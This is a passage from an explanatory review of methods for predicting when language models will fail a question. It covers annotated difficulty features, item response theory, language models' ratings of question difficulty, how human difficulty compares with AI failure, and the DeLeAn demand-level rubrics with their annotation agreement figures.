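| Epistemic Reasoning | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| MMLU Computer Security | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| MMLU US Foreign Policy | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MMLU College Chemistry | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| MMLU Econometrics | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Formal Fallacies | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Legal Support | 0.30 | 0.05 |
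| Abstract Narrative Understanding | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| OpenbookQA (science and common sense) | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The annotated features made a large difference on three tasks: Epistemic Reasoning, Formal Fallacies and Legal Support. A typical Epistemic Reasoning question asks whether "Amelia believes X" follows from "Charles remembers that Amelia believes X". It would not follow from "Charles suspects that Amelia believes X". Changing the verb hardly affects a readability score, but an annotator rating uncertainty would probably notice the change.

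GPT-4's annotations added almost nothing on the four MMLU subjects, which consist of multiple-choice exam questions. The high scores on these subjects should also be treated with some caution. MMLU has only about 100 test questions in each subject, but the paper reports over a thousand instances per task, so the data probably include several versions of each question. A random split could put versions of the same question in both the training and test sets. The readability measures had another advantage because the researchers computed them on the question together with its correct answer, which no assessor would have in practice.

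Neither description worked on the last four tasks in the table. HellaSwag and OpenbookQA had results from only six models, so difficulty could take seven values and was a noisy target to predict. The small number of models does not explain the failure on the LSAT, where the paper suggests that the difficulty comes from abilities beyond language.

Vocabulary, a measure of word rarity that a program can compute from a frequency list, was the most useful feature, with an average importance rank of 1.46 out of 11. Uncertainty followed at 2.38, noise at 5.77 and compositionality at 6, while reasoning and negation both averaged about 7. Such rankings are hard to interpret when features overlap, since the forest can use either of two similar features. For that reason, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) removed features that were strongly correlated with others before fitting a random forest to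 features such as readability and the number of solution steps.

All three researchers later worked on the *Nature* study, whose demand profiles extend this method. Zhou and colleagues note that the earlier work was smaller, gave the annotator examples of levels but no detailed rubrics, and had no dimensions for knowledge. Knowledge matters for questions like the MMLU one that asks what kind of attack the Heartbleed bug permits. Answering it takes little reasoning but requires knowing about a particular security flaw. Of the eleven features, only word rarity reflects that requirement, and only because "Heartbleed" is a rare word.

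Without written definitions of each level, a reasoning level of 2 may also mean different things for a chess question and a legal one. This mattered less in the 2024 study because every task had its own forest. It would matter a great deal for an assessor trained on some tasks and used on others, but the study did not test one.

### Features that go with hallucination

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, used similar annotations on a much larger scale. They covered 369,837 questions from 13 datasets but tested only one model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A language model recorded whether each question had features such as negation or a lack of specificity. The researchers then produced six paraphrases of each question and counted how many led to a hallucination (a plausible but false answer). They labelled a question safe if none did, borderline if one to three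 did, and risky if four or more did.

A lack of specificity multiplied the odds of a worse label by 2.38, complex clauses by 1.76 and negation by 1.36. Being clearly answerable multiplied the odds by 0.33. Rare words multiplied them by only 1.10, a much smaller effect than the 2024 ranking would suggest. This may be because the 2024 study averaged over many small models, which probably know fewer rare words than GPT-4o.

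The strongest associations kept the same direction when the researchers left out one dataset at a time. A single dataset is therefore unlikely to have produced them, but this check doesn't measure how well the features would predict failures on a new dataset.

### Exact features and general ones

The number of close carries is undefined for a chemistry question. If an engineer enters zero, the assessor may treat the question like an easy addition. A separate assessor for each type of task avoids this, but someone has to identify the type first and work out what makes each type hard.

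A feature that predicts errors precisely on one task can fail on a similar task. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested the noise formula for addition on multiplication by small models. For Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit numbers, the formula had an R² of −1.74, far worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Accuracy still fell as the number of carries rose, so this cruder feature transferred better than the formula.

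Even within addition, a crude count of carries can mispredict errors. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model got 96.8% to 100% of sums right when a carry ran through every digit, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits only suggested a long chain of carries. An assessor that predicted more errors for sums with more carries would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

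Which feature is most useful for predicting failures also depends on the system being tested. In the study by Bie and colleagues, close carries caused most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors came from misaligning the numbers. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three. All these features are irrelevant for a system that reliably uses a calculator.

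General features avoid the problem of missing values, but their relationship to failure can change from task to task. Watson and colleagues found that longer questions were associated with less hallucination across all the questions they studied, but with more hallucination among open-ended questions. Questions with the answer in an accompanying passage stayed low-risk at any length. An assessor trained mainly on questions with passages could therefore learn that length hardly matters and underestimate the risk of a long open-ended request.

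Moran and Whiting found a similar limit when they used surface features of the text in which models reasoned about their own confidence. A classifier trained on one of two mathematics benchmarks did somewhat better than chance on the other, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68, but transfer between mathematics and factual or legal questions was close to chance.

Exact features are worth measuring for a company that uses a model to add up invoices, because the task is fixed and the engineers can check which mistakes the model makes. A general chatbot receives too many kinds of request for anyone to do this for each kind. Its assessor needs features that apply to every request and keep the same meaning across subjects. Neither word counts nor loosely defined annotations meet both requirements.

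## How far does a single difficulty score go?

A difficulty score puts an invoice, a chemistry question and a legal query on one scale, which no task-specific feature can do. It is also the shortest description an assessor can receive. But researchers use "difficulty" for at least four different measurements, and the same question can be hard by one and easy by another.

### Four measurements called difficulty

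The table applies each measurement to the sum 48,273 + 31,629. The values are invented.

| Measurement | How researchers obtain it | Value for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Human failure rate | Give the question to many people and count the wrong answers | 12% of adults get it wrong |
| Human judgement or completion time | Ask people how hard the question looks, or time them as they solve it | People expect 35% of adults to get it wrong; solving it takes 30 seconds |
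| AI failure rate | Run many AI systems on the question and count the wrong answers | 2% of systems get it wrong |
| A language model's rating | Ask a language model how hard the question is | 10 out of 100 |

Only the AI failure rate is based on the kind of event an assessor has to predict. Moros-Daval and colleagues used this rate in their 2024 study of annotated features. The other three are substitutes that are often easier to get. Exam boards already have human failure rates for their questions, and a language model's rating takes one prompt. Each substitute helps an assessor only to the extent that it correlates with AI failure.

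### Separating difficulty from ability

A failure rate depends on who took the test. A question that 40% of medical students get wrong might defeat 95% of the public. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating an ability θ for each test taker and a difficulty b for each question. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

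P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A system with an ability of 1.2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 0.2, a 50% chance at difficulty 1.2, and an 18% chance at difficulty 2.7. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted this model to results from 172 language models on 22 datasets with 217,268 questions. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest, with an average AUROC of 0.83. Much of the predictive power came from the questions' difficulty rather than the models' ability. They also tried two versions with extra parameters for how sharply each question separates strong from weak test takers and how easy it is to guess. These did no better, probably because there were too few test takers to fit the extra parameters.

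Fitted difficulties also make it easy to update an assessor for a new version of a system, because only the system's ability, θ, has to change. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, Truong and colleagues estimated an ability of 0.99 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 0.02 for the November version. On a question with difficulty 0, the predicted chance of a safe response falls from 73% to 50%. In simulations on this benchmark, 31 well-chosen questions were enough to measure a test taker's ability with 95% reliability.

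The AUROC of 0.83 is for questions that other language models had already answered. A user's new request has no fitted b, because fitting b requires results on that request. Even if the test takers' abilities are known and each has an even chance of success, the standard error of b is 2/√N for N test takers. With 30 test takers, the minimum in this study, that is 0.37, and halving it takes 120. A forecast is no longer needed once even 30 systems have answered the request. If every test taker succeeds, b has no finite estimate, so the researchers had to drop such questions.

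A fitted b also depends on the population whose answers it was fitted to. Adding stronger systems to the pool lowers every b by a similar amount, which does little harm because the questions stay in the same order. A different kind of population can change the order. For example, a question about cricket scores may be harder than one about baseball scores for American pupils but easier for Indian ones. Difficulties fitted to students may therefore put questions in the wrong order for language models, and those fitted to older models may do the same for newer ones.

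### Estimating the difficulty of a new question

The older remedy is the linear logistic test model, an approach that *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) traces to work by Fischer in 1973. It builds the difficulty of a question from the mental operations needed to answer it:

b = Σₖ qₖ ηₖ

Here qₖ is the number of times the question requires operation k, and ηₖ is the difficulty that each use of the operation adds. Researchers estimate the ηₖ from questions that people or systems have already answered. The table uses invented values of η for two questions about the clinic that sees its first patient at 08:15 and another every 25 minutes. One question is when it sees the seventh patient, and the other is when it sees the second.

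| Operation | η | Uses, seventh patient | Uses, second patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the gaps between patients | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplying | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Converting minutes to hours | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding to a clock time | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Difficulty b** | | **2.0** | **0.2** |

A system with an ability of 1.5 would have a 38% chance of correctly answering the question about the seventh patient and a 79% chance on the other. These predictions don't require anyone to have answered either question first. The estimate also breaks the difficulty down by source, and counting the gaps accounts for almost half of it.

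However, someone has to list the operations for each type of task, as with carries in addition. The model also assumes that each use of an operation changes the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. This assumption fails for addition if a system gets each close carry wrong with a fixed probability, as in the rule that Bie and colleagues proposed. If that probability is 2%, going from one close carry to two halves the odds, but going from 15 to 16 lowers them by only 7%.

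The newer remedy is to predict b from the text. *R2DE* (2020) did this for newly written exam questions, and distinguished this kind of difficulty from readability, the target of most earlier work. Truong and colleagues applied the idea to language model benchmarks. They used Llama-3-8B to turn each question into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a linear model to predict b from the embedding. The predicted difficulties gave AUROCs close to those from fitted difficulties. However, every dataset contributed training questions, so this result does not show that the method would work on a new benchmark. Like any assessor built on embeddings, the predictor may also rely on a question's topic.

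Predicting how hard people will find a question has proved difficult, at least in medicine. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) describes an early large attempt by Ha and colleagues (2019), who used 12,038 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They combined word embeddings, 113 linguistic features, and measures of how hard each question was for an automatic search system. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with actual difficulty, so they accounted for about a tenth of the variation. No single feature had a correlation above about 0.11.

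Ha and colleagues blamed the rules for writing exam questions, which ban padding, needlessly complicated wording and grammatical hints at the answer, and so remove much of what a text feature could measure. Results were no better in a 2024 public competition on 667 USMLE questions, where the best of 17 teams had a typical error of 0.299, against 0.311 for always predicting the average difficulty.

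The difficulty of school test questions can be easier to predict. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, cite a study by Razavi and Powers of 5,170 mathematics and reading questions for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. A language model rated each question on features chosen by expert focus groups, and difficulty predictions based on those ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with actual difficulty. The wide range of ages probably helped, since a fifth-grade question is easy to tell from a kindergarten one. Medicine has no comparable list of expert-chosen features.

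### Can a language model judge what people find hard?

Asking a language model to rate difficulty requires neither the list of operations nor the training data. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on questions from four exams with difficulty data from real students. Each model received the question with its correct answer and estimated how hard the question was. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between the estimates and the real difficulties. ρ is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

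| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

GPT-5 answers these questions better but rated their difficulty less well on three of the four exams. The advanced models placed most questions in a narrow band at the easy end of the scale, so they overestimated the students. Their ratings also agreed more with one another than with the students' results, which limits the benefit of averaging several models. Telling a model to imagine a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects, but averaging GPT-5's ratings over all versions of the prompt raised its mean correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to averaging out noise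 rather than to the model imitating students successfully.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found the same bias in newer models. They used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, labelled easy, medium or hard, and tested the models on 217 of them. Their main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises confusing easy with hard more than confusing neighbouring levels. GPT-4.1's best score was 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model trained on labelled questions, scored 0.625, and a classifier that used only linguistic features scored 0.549. With so few test questions, differences of this size are uncertain.

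Of the 217 questions, 65 were hard. GPT-4.1 labelled 28 of these as hard, GPT-5.4 labelled three and GPT-5 none. GPT-5.4 rated 37 of them easy. GPT-5.4's kappa was only 0.197, but its rank correlation was 0.404, so its ratings still held some information about the order of difficulty. An assessor could use that order after rescaling the ratings, but a person who relied on the labels as given would expect almost no hard questions.

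Comparing two questions may be easier than placing one on a scale. In their study of language models as judges, Xiong and colleagues asked six models which of two questions more examinees would find difficult. They used the USMLE questions from the 2024 competition and 528 questions from the US certification exam for physician assistants (PANCE). Each question took part in at least 40 comparisons, and the models judged each pair in both orders. The researchers then gave every question a score s, using the Bradley–Terry model:

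P(i harder than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the test taker. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, picked the harder question about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its comparisons had a rank correlation with real difficulty of 0.42 on USMLE and 0.44 on PANCE, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 when it rated one question at a time. For most models, 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave about 95% of the benefit of 40 comparisons.

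The researchers also had 13 models answer the questions. The probability a model gave to the correct option predicted human difficulty better than whether the model answered correctly, because it distinguishes a confident success from a narrow one. Combining comparisons, answers and basic features such as question length gave correlations of 0.447 on 201 held-out USMLE questions and 0.480 on 158 PANCE questions. A single direct rating from Claude Opus 5, a much more recent model than GPT-5, did about as well, at 0.443 and 0.488. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.447 correlation is 0.33 to 0.55, so it is not clear that judges have improved much since GPT-5.

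Detailed instructions did not help either. In the companion study on sources of difficulty, Xiong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine training questions with their real difficulties and write a guide to what made them hard. All five commercial models in the study, including Claude Opus 5, ranked the difficulty of new questions less accurately with the guide than without it, some slightly and others clearly. The guide did make them use more of the scale. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest difficulty rating for any PANCE question was 58 out of 100.

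### Does human difficulty predict AI failure?

Even a perfect judge of human difficulty would be a poor assessor if AI systems failed on different questions from people. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied how closely human difficulty matched the failures of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They chose five tasks and a simple measure of difficulty for each. They asked people how likely the average person was to fail, and used the answers to put all the measures on one scale from 0 to 100. The examples in the table come from the paper.

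| Task | Measure of difficulty | An easier example | A harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Number of carries | 24,427 + 7,120 (35) | Adding a 22-digit number and a 20-digit number (99) |
| Anagrams | Number of letters | "efe" (18) | A 16-letter anagram (97) |
| Geography | How little known the city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) | Largest city within 39 km of Akil (100) |
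| Science | Human difficulty ratings | What light does in a diamond (37) | Missing reagents in a chemical reaction (100) |
| Transforming text | Word counts and number of character edits | Extracting the domain from an email address (39) | Sorting a patient's drugs from a long case history (65) |

Correctness fell as difficulty rose, and the two were strongly correlated for every task and model family except BLOOM on addition. People's expectations are therefore a useful guide to correctness within a task. But even the Toronto question gets a 92, because the scores are expected failure rates rather than measured ones and most participants were not experts.

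The relationship between human difficulty and model success was weakest on easy questions, where users would rely on it most. The models still failed on some of the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level of any task. The exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. In the other tasks, an assessor based on human difficulty would have been overconfident about easy questions.

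The study also separated wrong answers from avoidance, such as refusing to answer or giving an irrelevant reply. Models trained to follow instructions avoided fewer questions than the raw versions but gave more wrong answers, and avoidance hardly increased as questions got harder. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. An assessor that predicts only success or failure doesn't distinguish a refusal from a convincing error, although the error is more harmful.

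The newest of these models date from 2023, and the study left out systems that use tools or write out long reasoning. Li and colleagues made a more recent comparison. They treated 21 models as a class of students, used the models' answers to estimate a Rasch difficulty for each exam question, and compared it with the question's difficulty for real students.

| Exam | ρ, difficulty for models and for students | Questions that over 90% of models solved | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved |
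|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

The low figure for USMLE partly reflects a ceiling effect. Nearly all the models solve three quarters of the questions, so their results barely rank those questions, and any correlation with student difficulty will be weak. The Cambridge exam has much less of a ceiling, but the correlation is still only 0.31.

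Few questions were easy for students but hard for most models. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, at most 1.3% on any exam were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models. This is consistent with the errors on easy questions in 2024, because one system can fail a question without most systems failing it. The result suggests that human difficulty is now better at identifying questions that models will probably answer correctly than questions they will fail.

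A language model's own rating could still be useful if it reflected what is hard for models. Li and colleagues tested this by using each model's difficulty estimates to predict its own errors. The average AUROC was 0.56, and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 0.67. The result shows that such ratings are a weak input for an assessor. It doesn't support Li and colleagues' broader conclusion that models lack insight into their own limits, because the models saw the correct answer while rating and were estimating difficulty for students.

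Other recent tests give very different correlations, partly because the groups of questions they compare differ in size. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), Gemma 4 12B's accuracy on everyday reasoning correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy across 22 averages. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), o4-mini had a rank correlation of 0.929 with people, but over only seven types of sentence, so the difference is equivalent to two swaps between neighbours in the ranking. Averages like these show which kinds of question are hard, but an assessor must also rank questions of the same kind.

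Correlations for individual tasks are lower. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and small language models on code deliberately made hard to read. The rank correlations with human accuracy were between 0.30 and 0.47 for models trained to reason, and near zero for models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' results with test-takers' nationwide error rates on ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. Giving models more computation while they answered changed which questions they solved as well as how many, and the match with human difficulty differed between model families. The same human failure rate can therefore mean something different for the same model depending on how much computation it uses.

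The link is weaker still for strong models. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. GEITje 7B Ultra, a small Dutch model, solved 5% of the puzzles with no correct judgements and 25% of those with three. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct judgements. The researchers inspected these puzzles by hand and could not find a single cause.

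*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade schoolchildren's short answers, found no reliable link between human and model difficulty. It measured human difficulty by how much human graders disagreed, which differs from how often people fail. Graders may disagree because the marking instructions are vague, while a model may fail because of a child's spelling.

### Equally hard for different reasons

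Difficulty scores based on AI failures avoid the mismatch with people, but they still combine different causes of failure, as two PANCE questions show. In one, a woman with several conditions asks for a copper contraceptive coil, and the examinee must know which condition rules it out. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, which the examinee cannot work out from the case alone. In the other, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin has accidentally taken a double dose. Several responses are reasonable, and the examinee must see that skipping that evening's dose is enough. The guide written by Claude Opus 5 lists the coil question as an example of rare knowledge and the warfarin question as an example of competition between plausible options. These are a model's explanations of exam results, and nobody has tested them by changing the questions.

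Suppose both questions have a fitted difficulty of 1.0 and two systems each have an ability of 1.0. The actual chances in the table are invented.

| | Coil question | Warfarin question |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch prediction for either system | 50% | 50% |
| System X, with wide knowledge but poor judgement | 90% | 10% |
| System Y, with good judgement but gaps in knowledge | 10% | 90% |

The prediction of 50% is exactly right on average across the two systems but badly wrong for each. More data would not fix this, because the order of the questions in the Rasch model depends only on b. The order is therefore the same for every system, and two questions with the same b always get the same prediction for a given system.

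How much this matters depends on the systems being compared. When Truong and colleagues gave each model a separate ability for each dataset instead of one overall ability, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.87. They took the 0.83 as evidence that a single ability explains performance well. But their 172 models ranged widely in strength, and when some models are much better than others at nearly everything, one ability accounts for most of the differences between them. Overall ability is less helpful to a company choosing between two models of similar strength, because the differences it leaves out matter more. Separate abilities for each dataset also miss differences between questions in the same dataset, such as the two from PANCE.

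*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* warns that a single model's errors mix the difficulty of a question with that model's particular weaknesses. Those weaknesses are noise in a general measure of difficulty, but they are part of what an assessor has to predict. A difficulty score fitted to one system would include them, but the score for a new question would be the assessor's own prediction, and making it would still require some description of the question.

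The linear logistic test model describes a question by the operations it requires, but adds up their difficulties into one number before comparing the question with the system's ability. An assessor given the list itself could learn that system X fails on questions that require judgement and system Y on questions that require a rare fact.

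## How are demand profiles made, and can the annotations be trusted?

A list of operations covers only the tasks its author had in mind, so describing what any question requires takes a fixed set of scales that mean the same thing in law as in chemistry. Zhou and colleagues wrote such a set for text questions, called DeLeAn (short for "demand-level annotation"). They started from 14 general abilities that Hernández-Orallo and Vold listed in 2019, based on research into humans, animals and machines. Tolan and colleagues later wrote rubrics for these abilities, but their annotators recorded only whether a task needed each ability, while DeLeAn annotators record how much of it the task needs, from 0 to 5+.

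### The 19 scales

Zhou and colleagues kept seven of the abilities that apply to text and divided some of them, for a total of 11. They added five kinds of knowledge because the abilities alone could not account for success on questions about science or the humanities. The last three scales, called "extraneous", measure things that change the chance of success without changing the ability or knowledge tested.

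| Group | Scale | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Attention and scan | Finding or following particular items in a stream of information |
| Ability | Verbal comprehension | Understanding texts, stories and ideas |
| Ability | Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words |
| Ability | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts and analogies during the task |
| Ability | Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task |
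| Ability | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and directing one's own thinking |
| Ability | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Knowing what one knows and doesn't know |
| Ability | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want or feel |
| Ability | Logical reasoning | Applying rules or steps to reach a conclusion |
| Ability | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
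| Ability | Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding where objects are and how they interact |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, business, engineering and similar fields |
| Knowledge | Everyday | What most people in a society pick up from daily life and the media |
| Knowledge | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science, statistics |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology and similar fields |
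| Knowledge | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature and similar fields |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | How unlikely it is that the question has appeared in books, tests or online |
| Extraneous | Volume | The logarithm of the time a competent person needs to read and complete the task |
| Extraneous | Unguessability (0 to 100) | The percentage chance of a wrong answer when guessing or following obvious cues |

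Each extraneous scale deals with a way in which test results can mislead. A system may answer a well-known question correctly because it memorised the answer in training, so the rubrics include atypicality. Volume covers questions that are hard only because they combine many easy parts. If a system gets 95% of simple sums right, it gets a worksheet of ten completely right only 60% of the time, although no sum requires more quantitative reasoning than before. Unguessability separates multiple-choice questions from open ones. It is 75 for a question with four options and 90 for one with ten. On the project's website, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the researchers explain that a program computes this number from the answer options, so it needs no rubric. (ADeLe is their name for the 16,108 annotated questions.)

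Atypicality is harder to judge. Neither a person nor a language model can search a subject system's training data, so the rating is a guess at how familiar the question is. The rating can also go out of date, because a new question becomes familiar to later systems once people copy it around the internet.

Each of the 18 rubrics has a general description and six levels, with three examples per level. The table gives one example for each level of the "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction" rubric.

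| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Naming Abraham Lincoln's father |
| 1 | Continuing the sequence a, c, e, g |
| 2 | Inferring what "brolly" means from one sentence about rain |
| 3 | Learning the meaning and grammar of an invented word from many sentences |
| 4 | Learning Go after playing chess and Chinese chess |
| 5+ | Designing a new electronic instrument after studying the blueprints of others |

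Asking who Lincoln's father was gets a 0 on this rubric because the question requires only a fact, even though few people could answer it. The other rubrics also try to keep demands separate. Technical terms alone do not raise the verbal comprehension level, because they belong under knowledge. The verbal expression level depends on the simplest correct answer, so a multiple-choice question usually gets a 1, however long its options are.

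### What a level is supposed to mean

The researchers wanted level 3 to be about equally demanding on every scale, so they tied the levels to how many people could succeed. At level l, a random sample of 10ˡ people should have at least a 95% chance of containing someone who answers correctly. If a share p of all people can answer, the condition is

1 − (1 − p)^(10ˡ) ≥ 0.95

which gives p ≥ 1 − 0.05^(1/10ˡ), or roughly 3/10ˡ for all but the lowest levels. At level 3 the sample has 1,000 people, so p must be at least 0.3%.

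In the preprint's Methods section, Zhou and colleagues define a question's level as the highest l that meets this condition, but "highest" must be a slip for "lowest". A larger sample is more likely to contain a success, so a question that meets the condition at level 3 also meets it at every higher level. With "lowest", the definition works and each level covers a range of success rates.

| Level | Share of people who can answer | Rough guide in the Methods | Stage of education, for knowledge |
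|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% or more | | |
| 1 | 26% to 95% | Everyone | Elementary school |
| 2 | 3% to 26% | 1 in 10 | Middle school |
| 3 | 0.3% to 3% | 1 in 100 | High school |
| 4 | 0.03% to 0.3% | 1 in 1,000 | Undergraduate |
| 5+ | Below 0.03% | 1 in 10,000 or fewer | Graduate |

The 0.3% is therefore the lowest success rate at level 3, and a typical question at that level would have a rate nearer 1%. The rough guide, one person in 10ˡ⁻¹, fits these ranges from level 2 upwards. But a third version in the same section, used to convert unguessability to the common scale, puts a question with ten options at level 1 because one person in ten would guess correctly. The other two versions put a 10% success rate at level 2.

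The definition also has to exclude lucky guesses. Otherwise, no four-option question could be above level 2, because a quarter of people would get it right by picking at random. Each question also has 18 levels but only one success rate. The definition makes sense only if p is the share of people who have enough of one particular ability, whatever else the question requires, and no exam measures that share directly.

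In practice the researchers set the levels by judgement. They used statistics on how many people reach each stage of education to work out the rough guide for knowledge, then extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb. They considered calibrating some scales with generated problems, for instance by adding steps to a chain of reasoning, but concluded that each scale would then have its own units.

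This matters more for ability profiles than for a random forest. A random forest splits each scale at a threshold, so it uses only the order of the levels within that scale. Ability profiles depend on more than that order, because they come from fitting a curve to the levels and comparing the results across scales.

### Annotating one question

One of the published questions is about a girl called Miranda, who enlarges a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long in proportion, until it is 10 cm wide. The question asks for the new length and offers ten options. (The answer is 15 cm.)

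To annotate a question, a program writes 18 prompts, one for each rubric. Each prompt contains the full rubric, the question with its options, and an instruction to reason step by step and end with a fixed sentence that gives a whole number from 0 to 5. The program sends the prompts to a language model and reads the number from the last sentence. Zhou and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with the setting that removes most of the randomness from its output.

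The level for knowledge of formal sciences depends on the mathematics the question needs. Here it needs proportions, a middle-school topic, which suggests level 2, and both GPT-4o and the human annotators gave it a 2. No other demand of this question was higher, and the rubrics imply low levels for the rest. Verbal expression is at 1 because the answer is chosen from a list. Conceptualisation is at or near 0 because scaling a length is a standard procedure, and mind modelling is 0 because nobody's beliefs matter. With ten options, the unguessability is 90. The profile is the same for every subject system because the prompts contain nothing about who will answer.

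Annotating the whole collection took 289,944 ratings. The human annotators needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed between 2,900 and 5,800 hours. A language model makes the job practical, but once the assessor is in use, each new request needs 18 calls to the annotator, with up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning in each. For a short question, these calls can cost more than running the subject system. The annotations are therefore easier to justify when the subject system is expensive to run, when its mistakes have serious consequences, or when one profile serves assessors for many systems.

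### How well people and models agree

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers sampled 50 questions for each scale, with at least three from every level. Five of the paper's authors acted as annotators, and three of them independently rated each of the 900 questions. They then met to settle on one rating per question, using a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for bringing experts to agreement. If the highest and lowest ratings were two or more levels apart, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise they used the majority rating.

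The meetings revealed several causes of disagreement. Some annotators had misread words, mostly those whose main everyday language was not English. Some questions were beyond the annotators' expertise, and some ratings depended on the annotator's culture. In a few cases, annotators could not explain their ratings afterwards, possibly because they had been tired.

The researchers measured agreement with r_WG, an index that James, Demaree and Wolf introduced in 1984. For a single question, the standard formula is

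r_WG = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the ratings the question received, and σ² is the variance expected if annotators picked levels at random. With six equally likely levels, σ² is (6² − 1)/12, or about 2.92. The index is 1 for identical ratings and averages 0 for random ones. Researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good agreement.

The first column of figures in the table compares the human annotators with one another before the meeting. The other columns compare a language model with the human consensus.

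| Scale | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Applied sciences | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Formal sciences | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| **Average of all 18** | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

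Zhou and colleagues report the 0.74 for LLaMA, but its 18 published values average 0.77. They also describe GPT-4o's figures as Spearman correlations in one passage of the preprint, but the Methods section and the supplement to the *Nature* article give them as r_WG, a different measure.

GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the consensus than the annotators' ratings had been to one another. This does not show that GPT-4o annotates better than a person, because the annotators' meeting had removed some of their slips and misreadings from the consensus. DeepSeek-V3's ratings were almost as close overall, and assessors predict about as well with them as with GPT-4o's. LLaMA, a far smaller model, did worst on formal sciences and spatial reasoning.

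### How good is an agreement of 0.86?

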